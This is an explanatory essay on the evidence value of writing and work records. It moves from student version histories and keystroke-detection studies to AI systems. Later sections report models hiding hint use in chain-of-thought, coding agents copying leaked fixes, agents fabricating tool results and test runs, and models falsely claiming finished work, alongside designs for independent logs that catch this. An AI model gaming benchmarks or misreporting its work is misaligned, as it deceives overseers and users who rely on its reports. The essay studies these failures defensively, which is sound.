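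The investigator had four Word documents, which represented "up to 27 hours" of writing and editing. That figure is an upper limit because a document can stay open while its author is doing something else. The author and the publisher both provided documents showing how the story had developed between April and June 2025, when the author also communicated at length with the poet who had inspired it. The review found no evidence of generative AI, and in November the trustees confirmed the award.

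This is stronger evidence than drafts from the author alone, because the publisher and the poet could have contradicted a false account, and the drafts dated from more than a year before the accusation. If those dates are right, a forger would have had to prepare a false history long before anybody asked to see one. The prize was also more cautious than the Foundation, concluding that it had found no evidence of AI use rather than that it was satisfied there was none. Its conclusion is closer to what metadata can support, because the date of a sentence and the time spent on it don't show where it came from.

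From 2027, the Caine Prize will require declarations about AI from shortlisted writers and from publishers who submit stories. A declaration is weak evidence of how someone wrote a story, for the same reason that the Commonwealth writers' first assurances were. It may still deter some people, because a writer who signs a false one has broken a clear rule and has more to lose if found out.

### What a cheap-to-fake record can still do

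Many students who cheat do it carelessly. Some paste in an essay a minute before the deadline without considering what the version history will show. Checking histories catches them, provided the teacher asks about innocent reasons for a pasted block before accusing anyone. It also forces a student who wants to cheat to find another tool, perhaps pay for it, and take a deliberate step that would be hard to explain as a misunderstanding of the rules.

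In the earlier example of a class of 1,000 students, 800 did the work, and 720 of them have a genuine history. Suppose that 150 of the other 200 paste in an essay and 50 use an auto-typer that the teacher can't recognise. A gradual history then has a likelihood ratio of 3.6, and the teacher would be about 94 percent sure that a student with such a history had done her own work, up from 80 percent before seeing it. If 150 used the auto-typer and 50 pasted, the ratio would be only 1.2 and the probability about 83 percent. The value of version histories therefore depends heavily on how many cheats paste instead of using an auto-typer, and the advertisements on TikTok are an attempt to reduce that number.

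A history can also help a student whom a detector has wrongly flagged. If her teacher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she wrote the essay, a record with a likelihood ratio of 3.6 raises that to about 78 percent, which may be enough to stop a misconduct case that rests on little else. The real figure may be somewhat higher. Companies that sell auto-typing often sell humanisers with it, so a student who faked a history would probably have disguised the prose as well, making a detector less likely to flag it.

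Universities such as Texas A&M therefore give reasonable advice when they tell students to keep drafts. A student who shares her drafts with a tutor as she works will have a stronger record. The drafts also give an examiner something specific to ask her about. A panel is wrong to treat a believable history as proof of authorship, or to treat the lack of a history as proof that the student didn't write the text.

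### The cost to honest writers

An essay in the newsletter theslowpanic calls the extra effort of proving one's honesty a "verification tax". It describes a student who is accused of using AI and has no drafts to show. She might have deleted her rough work because nobody had told her to keep it. Once her instructor asks for evidence, she can't honestly create any. A cheat who planned ahead may have a fuller record than she does.

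McLennan makes a similar complaint on behalf of artists. Some document everything while others work without notes, and a demand for evidence favours the first group regardless of how good or honest the work is. Universities can reduce this unfairness for students by announcing before an assignment which records they expect and supplying software that saves them automatically. This is harder for a prize that accepts work from thousands of strangers, many of whom finished their stories before they thought of entering.

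The burden probably also falls more heavily on people without a reputation. theslowpanic argues that an established writer can have a publisher or university vouch for her, while a newcomer has only the work and whatever traces of it she kept. The author presents this as an inference and says nobody has measured it comprehensively. The Commonwealth prize fits the argument, since it is free to enter and judged anonymously, and the Foundation says many finalists are early in their careers.

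Accusations may also fall unevenly. Mutsaka (2026) reported in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* that some people on social media asked whether critics were unfairly targeting Black authors with claims of AI use. Two prize disputes can't settle that question. But the test Goldbach cites, in which detectors wrongly flagged most of the essays by non-native English speakers, gives some reason to worry about who has to defend themselves. If one group is accused more often, its members will have to show their drafts more often, even if every panel that reads those drafts is fair.

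A detailed history can also expose the writer by showing when a student works, how fast she types, when she loses concentration, and every sentence she deleted. theslowpanic points out that it may reveal a disability, fatigue or difficulty with the language. The details that make a history harder to fake are often the ones she would least like to share, and monitoring the keyboard and browser to catch auto-typers collects more of them.

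Tools differ in how much of a writer's revision history they expose. According to Draftback, the revision data it uses never leaves the user's browser, so a student could replay her history for a teacher without sending it to another company. The teacher would still see the sentences she abandoned. A university could limit this by opening histories only when it has a specific doubt about an essay, but then fewer forgers would expect their histories to be checked.

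Explaining an unusual record can reveal as much about a writer as the record itself. When Nazir explained to a newspaper how he had written a short story, he said that he dictates his fiction because a chronic health condition makes it difficult for him to work at a desk for long.

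## Genuine records of copied work

An auto-typer produces a false record, because the history shows typing that no person did. If a student types out a generated essay by hand, the history is accurate, since a person did press those keys in that order at the recorded times, but the claim that she wrote the essay is false.

Transcription means going through the recorded steps while reproducing a solution obtained elsewhere. Every recorded event happened, but the person or agent in the record did not originate the solution. This differs from forgery, where at least one event did not happen as recorded. Staged corrections fall between the two. For example, a student who types a clumsy sentence in order to replace it really does delete it, but she never meant to keep it.

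### The price of copying

Copying an essay takes about as long as typing it. Condrey (2026) estimates in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* that 500 words take about ten minutes at 50 words a minute. The 1,000-word essay from the earlier examples would take 20 minutes to copy, a thirtieth of the ten hours it takes to write.

The forgery cost takes copying into account, because it is the cost of the easiest way to get past the reader's check. Suppose, with invented figures, that a student could alter a stored version history in five minutes or copy the work in 20. If the university seals its records so that altering one would take a thousand hours, the forgery cost rises only to 20 minutes, and stronger protection against tampering would not raise it further. Condrey makes the same point about timestamps sealed by a security chip, which could stop software from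 inventing the timing but could not stop a person from copying.

Supervising the student does more to make copying difficult than sealing the record does. Without a phone or a second screen, the student has to memorize the essay first. Copying also saves little effort when most of the honest work is carrying out the steps rather than finding them. A marathon runner, for example, gains very little from knowing the route. But most of the work of writing an essay or repairing software is finding out what to write.

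### Keystroke studies that detect copying

People who compose a text pause and revise differently from people who copy one, and several research teams have tried to use this to tell them apart. Crossley, Holmes and colleagues (2024) report the most impressive result in *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs*. Before ChatGPT's release, they paid online workers to write argumentative essays in 30 minutes and logged every keystroke. They had other workers copy 500 of the better essays word for word, with the original displayed beside the typing area.

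| Average per essay | Composed | Copied |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a pause (counting gaps over 0.2 seconds) | 1.65 seconds | 0.75 seconds |
| Characters inserted into earlier text | 308 | 11 |
| Words deleted | 115 | 17 |

Crossley and colleagues trained a model on 65 such measures from 70 percent of the essays and tested it on the rest. It classified 99 percent correctly, with three mistakes in 300. If that held in a classroom, a log that looked composed would have a likelihood ratio of around 100 in favor of the student having composed the essay rather than copied it.

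The result probably wouldn't hold for students trying to pass as the author, who would behave differently from the copiers in the study. The researchers had told the copiers to copy verbatim, so they had no reason to hide what they were doing. Some honest writers also barely revise. Two of the misclassified essays were on topic and well written, but one writer had made no insertions and the other had made three.

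In *Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs*, Kundu, Mehta and colleagues (2024) had 40 students answer questions in two sessions, first unaided and then with tools such as ChatGPT. They also used two older datasets in which people either wrote freely or retyped a text. Their neural network was right 75 to 86 percent of the time when it was trained and tested on data from similar conditions, and 52 to 81 percent when the conditions differed.

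On the 40 students, the network missed 23 percent of the assisted writing and flagged 28 percent of the genuine writing, so a pass had a likelihood ratio of about 3. When the researchers combined all the datasets and tested the network on people it had not been trained on, accuracy fell to between 64 and 67 percent, and the ratio for a pass fell to about 1.5. A ratio that low would barely change a teacher's mind. The network would also wrongly flag about 40 percent of honest students.

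An overlapping team got better results with different methods. In *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used data from 34 students who had copied ChatGPT's answers, and added text features such as spelling mistakes to the typing measures. By the paper's stated definitions, their best model flagged 12 percent of genuine responses and missed 4 percent of copied ones, though elsewhere the paper swaps the two labels. When the team trained the same model on the older datasets and tested it on AI-assisted writing, it put almost every response in one category.

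Mehta and colleagues also recruited 90 more people, who reworded the AI's answers as they typed. The model's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 90.9 for copied text but only 76.4 for reworded text. Their neural network scored 86.9 on the reworded text. Rewording is probably closer to what a careful cheat would do, and it also makes the work's origin harder to judge, because the cheat has chosen many of the words but not the argument.

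### Condrey's case against timing

Condrey argues that keystroke timing can show that a person was typing but not that the person originated the text. He focuses on how uneven the typing is, measured as the standard deviation of the gaps between keystrokes divided by the average gap. A value below about 0.27 indicates a machine.

He applied this measure to the copying sessions from Kundu and colleagues' dataset. The 34 sessions in which students copied model-written essays had an average score of 0.991. The difference from composed sessions in the same dataset was 0.14 standard deviations, a statistic called Cohen's *d*. For people typing fixed phrases, Condrey gives a much larger difference of 1.28. If both groups' scores follow bell curves and each group is equally common, the lowest possible error rate from one measure is

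error rate = Φ(−*d*/2)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. This comes to 26 percent for a difference of 1.28 and 47 percent for 0.14. A coin toss would be wrong 50 percent of the time.

A stricter threshold doesn't help. Condrey measured how many of 13,000 genuine sessions each threshold would reject. He doesn't give the matching figures for copied sessions, but we can estimate them from those sessions' average and spread.

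| Lowest score accepted | Genuine sessions rejected | Copied sessions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0% | None |
| 0.70 | 5.9% | None |
| 0.80 | 16.3% | About 6% |
| 0.90 | 32.6% | About 23% |
| 1.00 | 52.7% | About 53% |

The last three figures for copied sessions are based on an assumed bell curve, and the genuine sessions come from a different group of people. Even so, no threshold in the table flags a usefully larger share of copied sessions than of genuine ones. Condrey and Mehta et al. also report that software-generated timing can get past detectors of this kind.

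Condrey also offers a proof that timing contains no information about who originated a text. The proof assumes that a person typing a given text would produce the same timing pattern whether composing or copying it, and the conclusion follows almost immediately. He calls this assumption idealized and accepts that real writers violate it by pausing to think, so the proof adds little to the measurements.

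The measurements are good evidence against the unevenness score, but not against keystroke logs in general. Crossley and colleagues' averages imply a difference in pause length of about 1.35 standard deviations, almost ten times the difference Condrey found with his measure. Their model also used insertions and deletions, and Condrey explicitly excludes systems that examine revisions.

He is less reliable on the research he criticizes. He writes that earlier studies tested only text that software had inserted and never considered copying, yet his 34 copying sessions come from one of those studies. He credits the figure of 1.28 mainly to Kundu and colleagues, whose paper doesn't report it.

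Condrey also has a commercial interest in the dispute. His company, Writerslogic, is developing a rival approach. It applied for a patent on process evidence in January 2026, the month his paper is dated, according to a disclosure on the website of the IETF, the internet standards body.

*Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) describes part of this approach, a check for whether a writer pauses longer before difficult words and constructions, as people tend to do when composing. The check can work only if composing a text and copying it produce different timing, and the earlier proof assumed they do not. In tests against several kinds of fake, the check rated a randomly chosen genuine session as more genuine than a randomly chosen fake 83 percent of the time. That is well above chance but too low to settle a misconduct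 case.

Condrey estimates that a copier would need 30 to 60 minutes to work out where the pauses belong, memorize a 1,500-word text and rehearse a convincing performance of it. He calls this comparable to composing the text from scratch. Typing adds half an hour, for a total of 60 to 90 minutes. Copying takes as long as honest work only for someone who can write 1,500 finished words in that time. At the pace of the earlier example, writing the essay would take 15 hours.

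### Models that used a hint and wrote a derivation

A language model can also take an answer from elsewhere and present it with reasoning that seems to lead to it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's opinion about the answer or the answer itself hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint.

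*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. In the rest, the chain of thought would have looked like an ordinary derivation. Chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so length was not a sign of honest work.

These records are as genuine as the student's keystrokes, because the model wrote that reasoning before its answer. Sealing the log would not help. A reviewer could see from the hint in the question that an answer had been available, but not whether the model had relied on it. Producing the record also takes the model almost no extra work, because it writes a chain of thought either way.

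Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. The models acknowledged the hint in between 39.7 percent of cases (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9 percent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Training method and model family predicted the acknowledgment rate better than model size did. A keyword search found an acknowledgment in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers, so readers who see only the answers miss most of them.

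So derivations from some models deserve more trust than derivations from others, and the 2025 figures shouldn't be applied to every model. Young's percentages are also approximate. In earlier work on the same 10,276 cases, he found that the overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points depending on how he classified the responses.

Whether a model acknowledges a hint also seems to depend on the kind of hint. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. The second figure is more troubling for detecting copying, because a copied solution is usually a helpful one.

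Multiple-choice questions make it easy to write a derivation without doing the work, because there are only four possible answers and a model can produce a plausible argument for several of them. A hint is less useful on a task that a model can't solve without writing out its reasoning.

### Coding agents that looked up the fix

Researchers often test coding agents on real bugs that programmers have already repaired. They restore the project to its state just before the repair and ask the agent to fix the bug. Most projects use Git, which stores a history of every change. If the researchers leave the later history in the agent's copy, that history includes the programmers' repair.

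*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes one such case. Before editing any code, the agent wrote that it would look for the original fix. It searched the history once, for the bug report's number, and found the change that had fixed the bug. Its edits then followed that change almost line for line, and its final message referred to "the fix pattern used before".

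Unlike the traces in the hint experiments, this one did not read like a derivation. The agent had to run a command to get the answer, so the harness's log recorded the search, and the agent did not try to hide it. A log of everything that passes between an agent and its tools is therefore better evidence about copying than a student's version history, which doesn't record what she reads on her phone.

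Other researchers measured how much these lookups helped by removing the later history and rerunning the same tests. *SWE-Bench-Pro* and *SWE-bench-Multilingual* are two collections of such bugs.

| Agent's model | Test | Change in success rate after removing later history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | *SWE-Bench-Pro* | −6.9 points (57.5% to 50.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | *SWE-Bench-Pro* | −3.7 points |
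| GPT-5.4 | *SWE-Bench-Pro* | −3.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | *SWE-bench-Multilingual* | −8.0 points |
| Kimi 2.6 | *SWE-bench-Multilingual* | −5.0 points |

The first three results come from *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) and the other two from *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026). *Claw-SWE-Bench* tested eight models and found that none did better after the cleanup. The people preparing that test had removed the later history from Python projects but not from the others.

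Searching the logs for suspicious commands is a cruder check. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* reports that Opus 4.6 used one particular Git command to open the change containing the official fix in 4.7 percent of tasks. When the Git history was removed, its success rate fell by 6.9 percentage points. Some of the difference between these figures may be chance, but other commands can display the same fix, and a search for that one command would miss them.

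A broader search can instead flag honest work. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bans two common commands for reading the history. For agents it can't restrict, it counts an otherwise successful run as a failure if either command appears in the trace. This is a sensible precaution in a test, but it also penalizes an agent that read the history and found nothing useful.

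Outside a test, looking up an earlier fix is often good practice, and the company with the broken login page would probably be pleased with one. Copying matters when a reader takes the result as evidence that the agent can diagnose bugs. Even if the log shows no lookup, the model may have memorized the fix in training.

### Evidence of originating the work

Keystrokes alone are weak evidence of a text's origin, so a reader might look for signs that the writer changed her mind, such as an abandoned paragraph or a revision that altered the argument rather than the spelling. Condrey recommends this kind of evidence, arguing that copiers mostly type from left to right and correct only typing errors.

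A student who copies an essay can easily match the amount of revision in honest writing. Honest writers in Crossley and colleagues' experiment deleted an average of 115 words per essay, and typing 115 extra words takes a little over two minutes at 50 words a minute. To fake revisions of the argument too, she could ask a language model for an earlier version of the essay with a weaker argument, type that in, and then revise it into the final one. If she had to replace half of the earlier version, she would type 1,500 words instead of 1,000, which adds ten minutes. Even if finding her place and making the changes took another hour, she would finish in about an hour and a half, while doing the work honestly takes ten hours.

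A reader may be able to spot staged revisions, perhaps because every abandoned idea is tidy and leads neatly to its replacement, but this would need to be tested. Condrey says that researchers still need a collection of copied texts with faked revisions before they can build detectors.

He also suggests interrupting the writer with a question, such as why she chose an example. A copier who hasn't understood the text will struggle to answer. The questions test whether she understands the text rather than whether she wrote it, since a student could study a generated essay until she could defend every sentence. That may be enough for a teacher who mainly wants to know whether she has learned the material. Condrey acknowledges that the interruptions could also make honest students write worse.

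For coding agents, failed attempts in an independent log are some evidence that the agent searched for the solution, but an agent that already had the fix could use some extra computation to make a few wrong edits first. Removing the later history and rerunning the agent gives stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on interpreting the trace. Across hundreds of tasks, this shows how much a model relied on leaked fixes, but not which of its successes depended on them. A teacher has only one essay from each student, and can't make the student forget the generated answer and redo the assignment.

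## Traces that AI agents write about their own work

When a coding agent looks up somebody else's fix, the harness logs the command, but the agent can leave the lookup out of its own account of the run. It can also describe a test run that never took place.

### Who writes each record

An agent's run can leave four kinds of record: the model's reasoning, its final report, the harness's log of tool calls, and the logs of outside services the agent uses, such as a bank, an airline's booking system or a code-hosting site.

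| Record | Who writes it | What it takes to add an action that never happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The model | A sentence |
| Final report | The model | A sentence |
| Harness log | Software controlled by whoever runs the agent | Permission to change the log |
| Outside log | The service that received the call | The service's help, or a break-in |

An agent with free run of a machine may have permission to change the harness's log, and in that case the log isn't independent.

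A harness can record much more than tool calls. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, describes a research tool that attaches a logger to the harness without exposing the logger to the agent. The logger keeps every tool call, every change to the agent's files, and the full text the model received before each step. Hagar used the tool to study which news sources agents cite, but a log like this would also show whether a test result ever reached the model.

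Such a log also contains the model's own words. It proves that the model wrote "I ran the tests", but not that the model ran them, unless the log also contains a test run.

### The price of an invented test run

Suppose the agent repairing the login page should run a 20-minute test suite and report the result in about 200 tokens, the word fragments by which companies charge for language models. *Behold Mythos!* gives the list price of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, as $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million tokens written. At that price, writing a 200-token report costs one cent whether or not the agent ran the tests, but a real result also requires the 20-minute run.

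| | Invented result | Real result |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the 200-token report | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| Requesting the run (50 tokens) and reading its output (200 tokens) | Nothing | Under half a cent |
| Renting a machine for the run at $0.085 an hour | Nothing | About 3 cents |
| Waiting | A few seconds | 20 minutes |

The token counts are assumptions, and the machine price comes from Condrey's draft on authorship records. A harness that resends a 50,000-token conversation along with the test output would add 50 cents at the list price.

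The bigger difference is that a real run can expose a fault, which the agent must repair before it can truthfully report success. Suppose each run has an even chance of exposing a fault, and each repair takes 20,000 written tokens, which cost $1. On average, the agent then needs two runs and one repair. Even excluding the cost of resending the conversation, that comes to about $1.08, plus 40 minutes of waiting, while the invented report still costs one cent. Because the agent has already read the code, its invented report can also name the right test files and give a believable count of tests.

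A model doesn't pay for its tokens or mind waiting, so the costs of forgery and honest work affect its behavior mainly through training, when developers reward the runs that a grader accepts. If the grader reads only the report, an invented success earns the same reward as a real one, even in runs where the tests would have failed. The decision rule for forgers therefore describes which habits such training is likely to strengthen. Finding out how often a particular model invents results requires experiments.

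### Tasks the agent cannot do

Now suppose the test tool is broken. The honest-work cost is then infinite, while the invented report still costs one cent. If the agent is rewarded only for reporting success, it can earn that reward only by inventing the report.

Developers can change this by also rewarding an agent for admitting that it failed. Let an accepted report be worth 1 and an honest admission *R*, and let *d* and *S* be the chance of exposure and the further penalty, as in the forger's decision rule. Ignoring the one cent, invention pays when

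1 − *d*(1 + *S*) > *R*, or equivalently *d* < (1 − *R*)/(1 + *S*)

If an agent gets no reward for admitting that it didn't do the work and no penalty for inventing it, the agent gains by inventing unless exposure is certain. If the penalty is as large as the reward, a 50 percent chance of exposure is enough to remove that advantage. If an admission also gets half the reward, 25 percent is enough, but the agent may then give up on hard tasks that it could have done.

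Ordinary work often includes tasks that an agent cannot complete, such as when a tool is broken or a file will not open. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested agents with everyday obstacles like these, whereas earlier studies had often used contrived situations. An agent might report that a download had succeeded and hand over a file it had made up. A reader who checked only that the file existed would accept it.

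Anthropic has tested its own models on requests of this kind. *Honesty & Hallucinations* describes two sets of 500 prompts from the Claude Mythos Preview system card (a developer's published report on a model's behavior and risks). One set contains requests for things like running code or querying a database when the model has no tool to do so. The other contains prompts that refer to missing attachments. Both sets are easy to grade because the model must have invented any result it reports.

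An agent may also falsely signal success without writing a false sentence. In one environment from *Why do models task game*, the agent has to make a dashboard's charts appear correctly in under 150 milliseconds. A script inside the project tests both requirements, but the automatic checks on submitted code test neither. The agent can therefore mark its work as ready for review without meeting the requirements.

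### Invented actions without any tools

In April 2025, the nonprofit lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, a study of an early version of an OpenAI reasoning model. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, but it often claimed to have run code. In one conversation, it claimed to have run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the results into its answer. When users challenged such claims, it tended to defend them by inventing more details.

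Transluce's researchers first saw the model's false claims about running code during their own conversations with it. They then built an AI investigator that steered conversations toward such claims, and used automatic classifiers to find them. Because the model had no way to run code, the researchers could be sure the claims were false without a log. The investigator was built to elicit these claims, so the study can't show how often ordinary users would have encountered them.

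It also does not establish that the model was lying. One explanation Transluce considered is that models in this series lose their earlier reasoning between turns of a conversation. A model asked how it got a number may have no record of how it did so, and may write the most plausible account instead.

### Fabricated tool use in 13 models

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) had 13 models carry out tasks such as reporting a city's weather, booking a medical appointment or checking whether two drugs interact. The tools were simulated, and most always gave the same answer to the same request, so Gurram could recompute what they should have returned. Ten models attempted 200 tasks each, and the other three attempted 50. Gurram counted a run as fabricated if no tool had returned anything but the final answer still claimed a result or an action that required a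 tool.

| Model | Runs with a tool call | Fabricated, by fixed rule | Fabricated, by an AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 99% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 10.5% | 12% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 59.5% | 18% | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 42.5% | 48.5% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 5% | 38.5% | 65.5% |

The fixed rule rarely flagged a run that the judge cleared, but it missed about a third of the runs that the judge flagged, so Gurram treats the rule's rates as minimums. Nobody has yet checked the judge's verdicts on fabrication against human judgments.

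The harness caused much of the problem. Among the commercial models, 469 runs contained no tool call, and in 462 of them the model had written both a tool request and a final answer in the same output. The harness gave priority to the final answer and ended the run without carrying out the request. The answer contained the model's prediction of the tool's result.

A developer can prevent most of this by stopping the model's output as soon as it requests a tool. Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61 percent of runs in Gurram's harness but in 93.5 percent when it could use its built-in format for tool calls. The rates in the table therefore apply only to these models in this harness. The models are also fairly old, so the rates shouldn't be applied to the ones that companies sell now.

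Simulated tools don't seem to explain the fabrication. In a pilot on other tasks, four OpenAI models invented results in 13.8 percent of runs with simulated tools and 11.6 percent with real ones, a difference small enough to be chance.

### Why readers of the answer missed it

The benchmark's stored reference answers described the tasks without giving the correct results. One was just "Weather analysis for Mumbai". Comparing an agent's answer with that description can show that the answer is about the weather in Mumbai, but not whether the temperature came from the weather tool.

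Gurram scored each of 306 runs by Gemini-2.0-Flash in three ways. The model had called no tool in 94 percent of these runs. A simple word-matching rule accepted 63.4 percent of the answers, and a panel of three AI judges accepted 29.4 percent. A program that compared each answer with the tool calls the model made and the results they should have returned accepted 5.6 percent.

Human readers had the same trouble. Three annotators labeled 100 runs by various models and agreed unanimously on 91. The program could also check 85 of the runs, and it disagreed with the annotators' majority on 18 of them. The recomputed tool results supported the program in 16 of those cases and the annotators in none, although only one person decided these cases. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool. Agreement among careful readers is therefore weak evidence that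 they are right if they all see only the answer.

Fabrication can even make a model look more reliable. In an earlier version of the study, Gemini-2.0-Flash seemed to reject 95 percent of the errors that Gurram deliberately introduced into tool calls, but it had made hardly any calls for the errors to affect.

### False reports of finished work in 2026 system cards

Stronger models also report work they have not done. According to R&D World, the system card for GPT-5.6 describes "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". Forkast describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, updated a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation when it had not. OpenAI found the case in a deployment simulation based on its internal traffic. METR, an independent evaluator, tested Sol before release and found so much cheating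 that it could not produce a figure for the model's abilities.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that OpenAI blames "overeagerness to complete the task" and a tendency to read users' instructions too permissively. OpenAI advises people to supervise the model's coding work, particularly over long runs. A supervisor who read only the model's summaries would not have caught the false claim about the equation. This single case shows that a leading model can make such a claim in realistic work, but not how often that happens.

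Anthropic (2026) examined 886 sessions of everyday use of Claude Mythos 5 in its coding tool. It used Claude to pick out mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make, then sorted them by hand. The most common kind was stating an unverified guess as fact, with 41 instances, or fewer than one for every 20 sessions. The true number could be higher, because a model that screens a similar model's work may overlook the same things.

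Some models report their work far more honestly than others. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites the same system card for the rates of dishonest summaries of coding work, which were 4.6 percent for the new model and 65.2 percent for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. A false summary takes about as many tokens from either model, so forgery cost can't explain the fourteenfold difference. Training is a likelier explanation.

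If those rates were the chance that each model reports success after failing, and both models always reported success after succeeding, a report of success would have a likelihood ratio of about 22 from the new model and 1.5 from the old one. So a model's report on its own work can be fairly good evidence if the model rarely writes false ones, even though a false one costs a cent. But both rates come from the developer's own test, so a company would need to measure the rate in its own harness and on its own tasks.

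### Lies, guesses and mistakes

A false report is deceptive if the agent had information showing it was false and made the claim anyway. Otherwise it may be a guess or a mistake. Readers usually can't tell which from the final report alone, but the log can help by showing what information had reached the model.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* instructs a reviewer making this comparison to collect every statement the agent made to the user about the state of the work, such as "All builds and tests pass", and check each against the trace. The instructions distinguish claiming an action that the trace shows did not happen from asserting success while leaving out an error that appeared in a tool's output. An omitted error is usually the better evidence of deception because the model had received the error message, though it may have overlooked one line in a long output.

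Most of Gurram's cases look more like guesses. The model wrote down the result it expected before any tool had run, and nothing it had received contradicted that result. The agents that couldn't open or download a file are harder to excuse. An agent that makes up a file after getting an error message and then reports a successful download has hidden the same failure twice. The false claim about the equation is an intermediate case, because the model's context would normally show which computations it had run, but a model can get this wrong during a long task.

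A reader deciding how much to trust a report only needs to know how often the agent reports success after failing, not whether it was guessing or deceiving. That difference matters more to the developer, because a better harness can prevent many guesses, but an agent that deceives to get its report accepted may learn to get past a new check.

### Comparing the account with an independent log

Vispute and Kadam's agent requested a search in Ashburn but reported one in Montreal. They propose an automatic way to catch such mismatches, in which the agent keeps structured notes on each step while three other programs record what it does.

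1. A small program sits between the agent and each of its tools, and copies every request and response to a log.
2. A hook in the command shell, the program that runs typed commands, records each command just before it runs.
3. A third program watches the agent's folders and records every file that the agent creates, changes or deletes.

The agent can read these logs but can't write to them. When the session ends, a fourth program matches the agent's notes against the logs. An action found only in the notes may be fabricated, and one found only in the logs is hidden. For actions found in both, the program compares the tool name and request details. It then calculates a fidelity score between 0 and 1.

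Checking an agent's trace against a log that the agent can't write to makes an invented test run much harder to get accepted. The agent would have to get a false entry into the log or actually run the tests. The check is also easy enough to apply to every run, so the chance of catching an invented tool call could be close to 100 percent.

An agent's report can score high on accuracy and still contain a serious lie. If an agent reports 40 real file searches and one invented test run, about 98 percent of the actions it reports are real, but the reader may care only about the tests. Vispute and Kadam therefore report separate rates for fabricated and hidden actions, which a reader should look at first.

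The logs probably have gaps as well. If the agent writes a Python program and runs it, the shell hook records the command that started the program but not everything the program then does. The program could contact a website, and the three logs would show only that command. Vispute and Kadam say the agent can't disable the hook, but they had not yet published measured fidelity scores, so nobody knows how well the design works against an agent that tries to evade it.

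### What a hash chain protects

An independent log is only useful if nobody has edited it since the run. A hash function helps by turning any text into a short fingerprint that changes when the text does. In a hash-chained log, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint of the entry before it:

*h*ₙ = H(entry *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁)

If somebody changes entry 100 in a log of 300 entries, fingerprints 100 through 300 all change. A person who holds the only copy can still forge the log, because an ordinary laptop can recompute those 201 fingerprints in a fraction of a second. The chain becomes hard to forge when somebody else already holds a copy of the last fingerprint.

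*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) combines several protections of this kind. The system packages the record of a whole run, signs it with a secret key, gets a timestamp from an outside authority, and enters it in a log designed so that nobody can remove or replace an entry unnoticed. Independent witnesses countersign the log's state, which makes it harder for its operator to show different versions to different people. In the paper's tests, the system detected all three types of tampering tried.

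These protections begin only once the record exists, so the chain preserves a false entry just as it does a true one. Seyedkazemi Ardebili warns that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record and that no later check will detect it. This matters when the company that sells an agent also runs the harness and holds the key. The agent may be unable to alter the log, but the company could, and it gains when customers believe that the agent did its work.

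A sealed log can also be incomplete. In tests, NovaFabric recorded every model call and tool call that it should have, but on average it captured only about 65 percent of the types of evidence listed for each scenario. It also drops entries when its storage is full, because its designer didn't want logging to slow down or stop the agent. So a missing entry is weak evidence that the action never happened, unless the system also reports what it failed to capture.

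Records from outside services reduce the need to trust the agent's operator. In Seyedkazemi Ardebili's Notarized Agents design, each service that receives a call signs a receipt, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a log that outside witnesses countersign. An operator would then need the bank's signature to fake a payment. Such receipts can't help with a test that the agent claims to have run on its own machine, since no outside service was involved. A company could address this by having another firm run the tests.

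### Running it again

NovaFabric can replay part of a recorded session, using the stored model responses instead of generating new ones. This shows whether those responses lead the rest of the program to the recorded actions. In ten test scenarios it never had to call a live model, but only two of ten sessions that used tools ran to completion, because the system did not yet substitute the stored tool results. Even a perfect replay would show only that the record is consistent, since someone could write false responses with matching actions and replay them just as well.

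Replaying the recorded tool requests is a better test of whether the recorded results are true. Gurram fed 10,396 of them back to the simulated tools, and every result matched except for dates that depended on the day of the run. An invented result would usually have failed this test. The test works only when a tool gives the same answer to the same request each time, so it won't work for a weather service or a frequently updated database.

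Test suites usually give the same result each time, so a company could rerun them for one report in ten, which at 20 minutes a run averages two minutes per report. But a rerun exposes an invented pass only if the tests fail. If that is true of half the invented passes, the chance of exposure is 5 percent, and by the earlier formula an agent that gets nothing for admitting failure would need to face a penalty 19 times the reward. Checking an independent log for the test run takes far less time, and it exposes an invented pass even when the code works.

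### A real call that changed nothing

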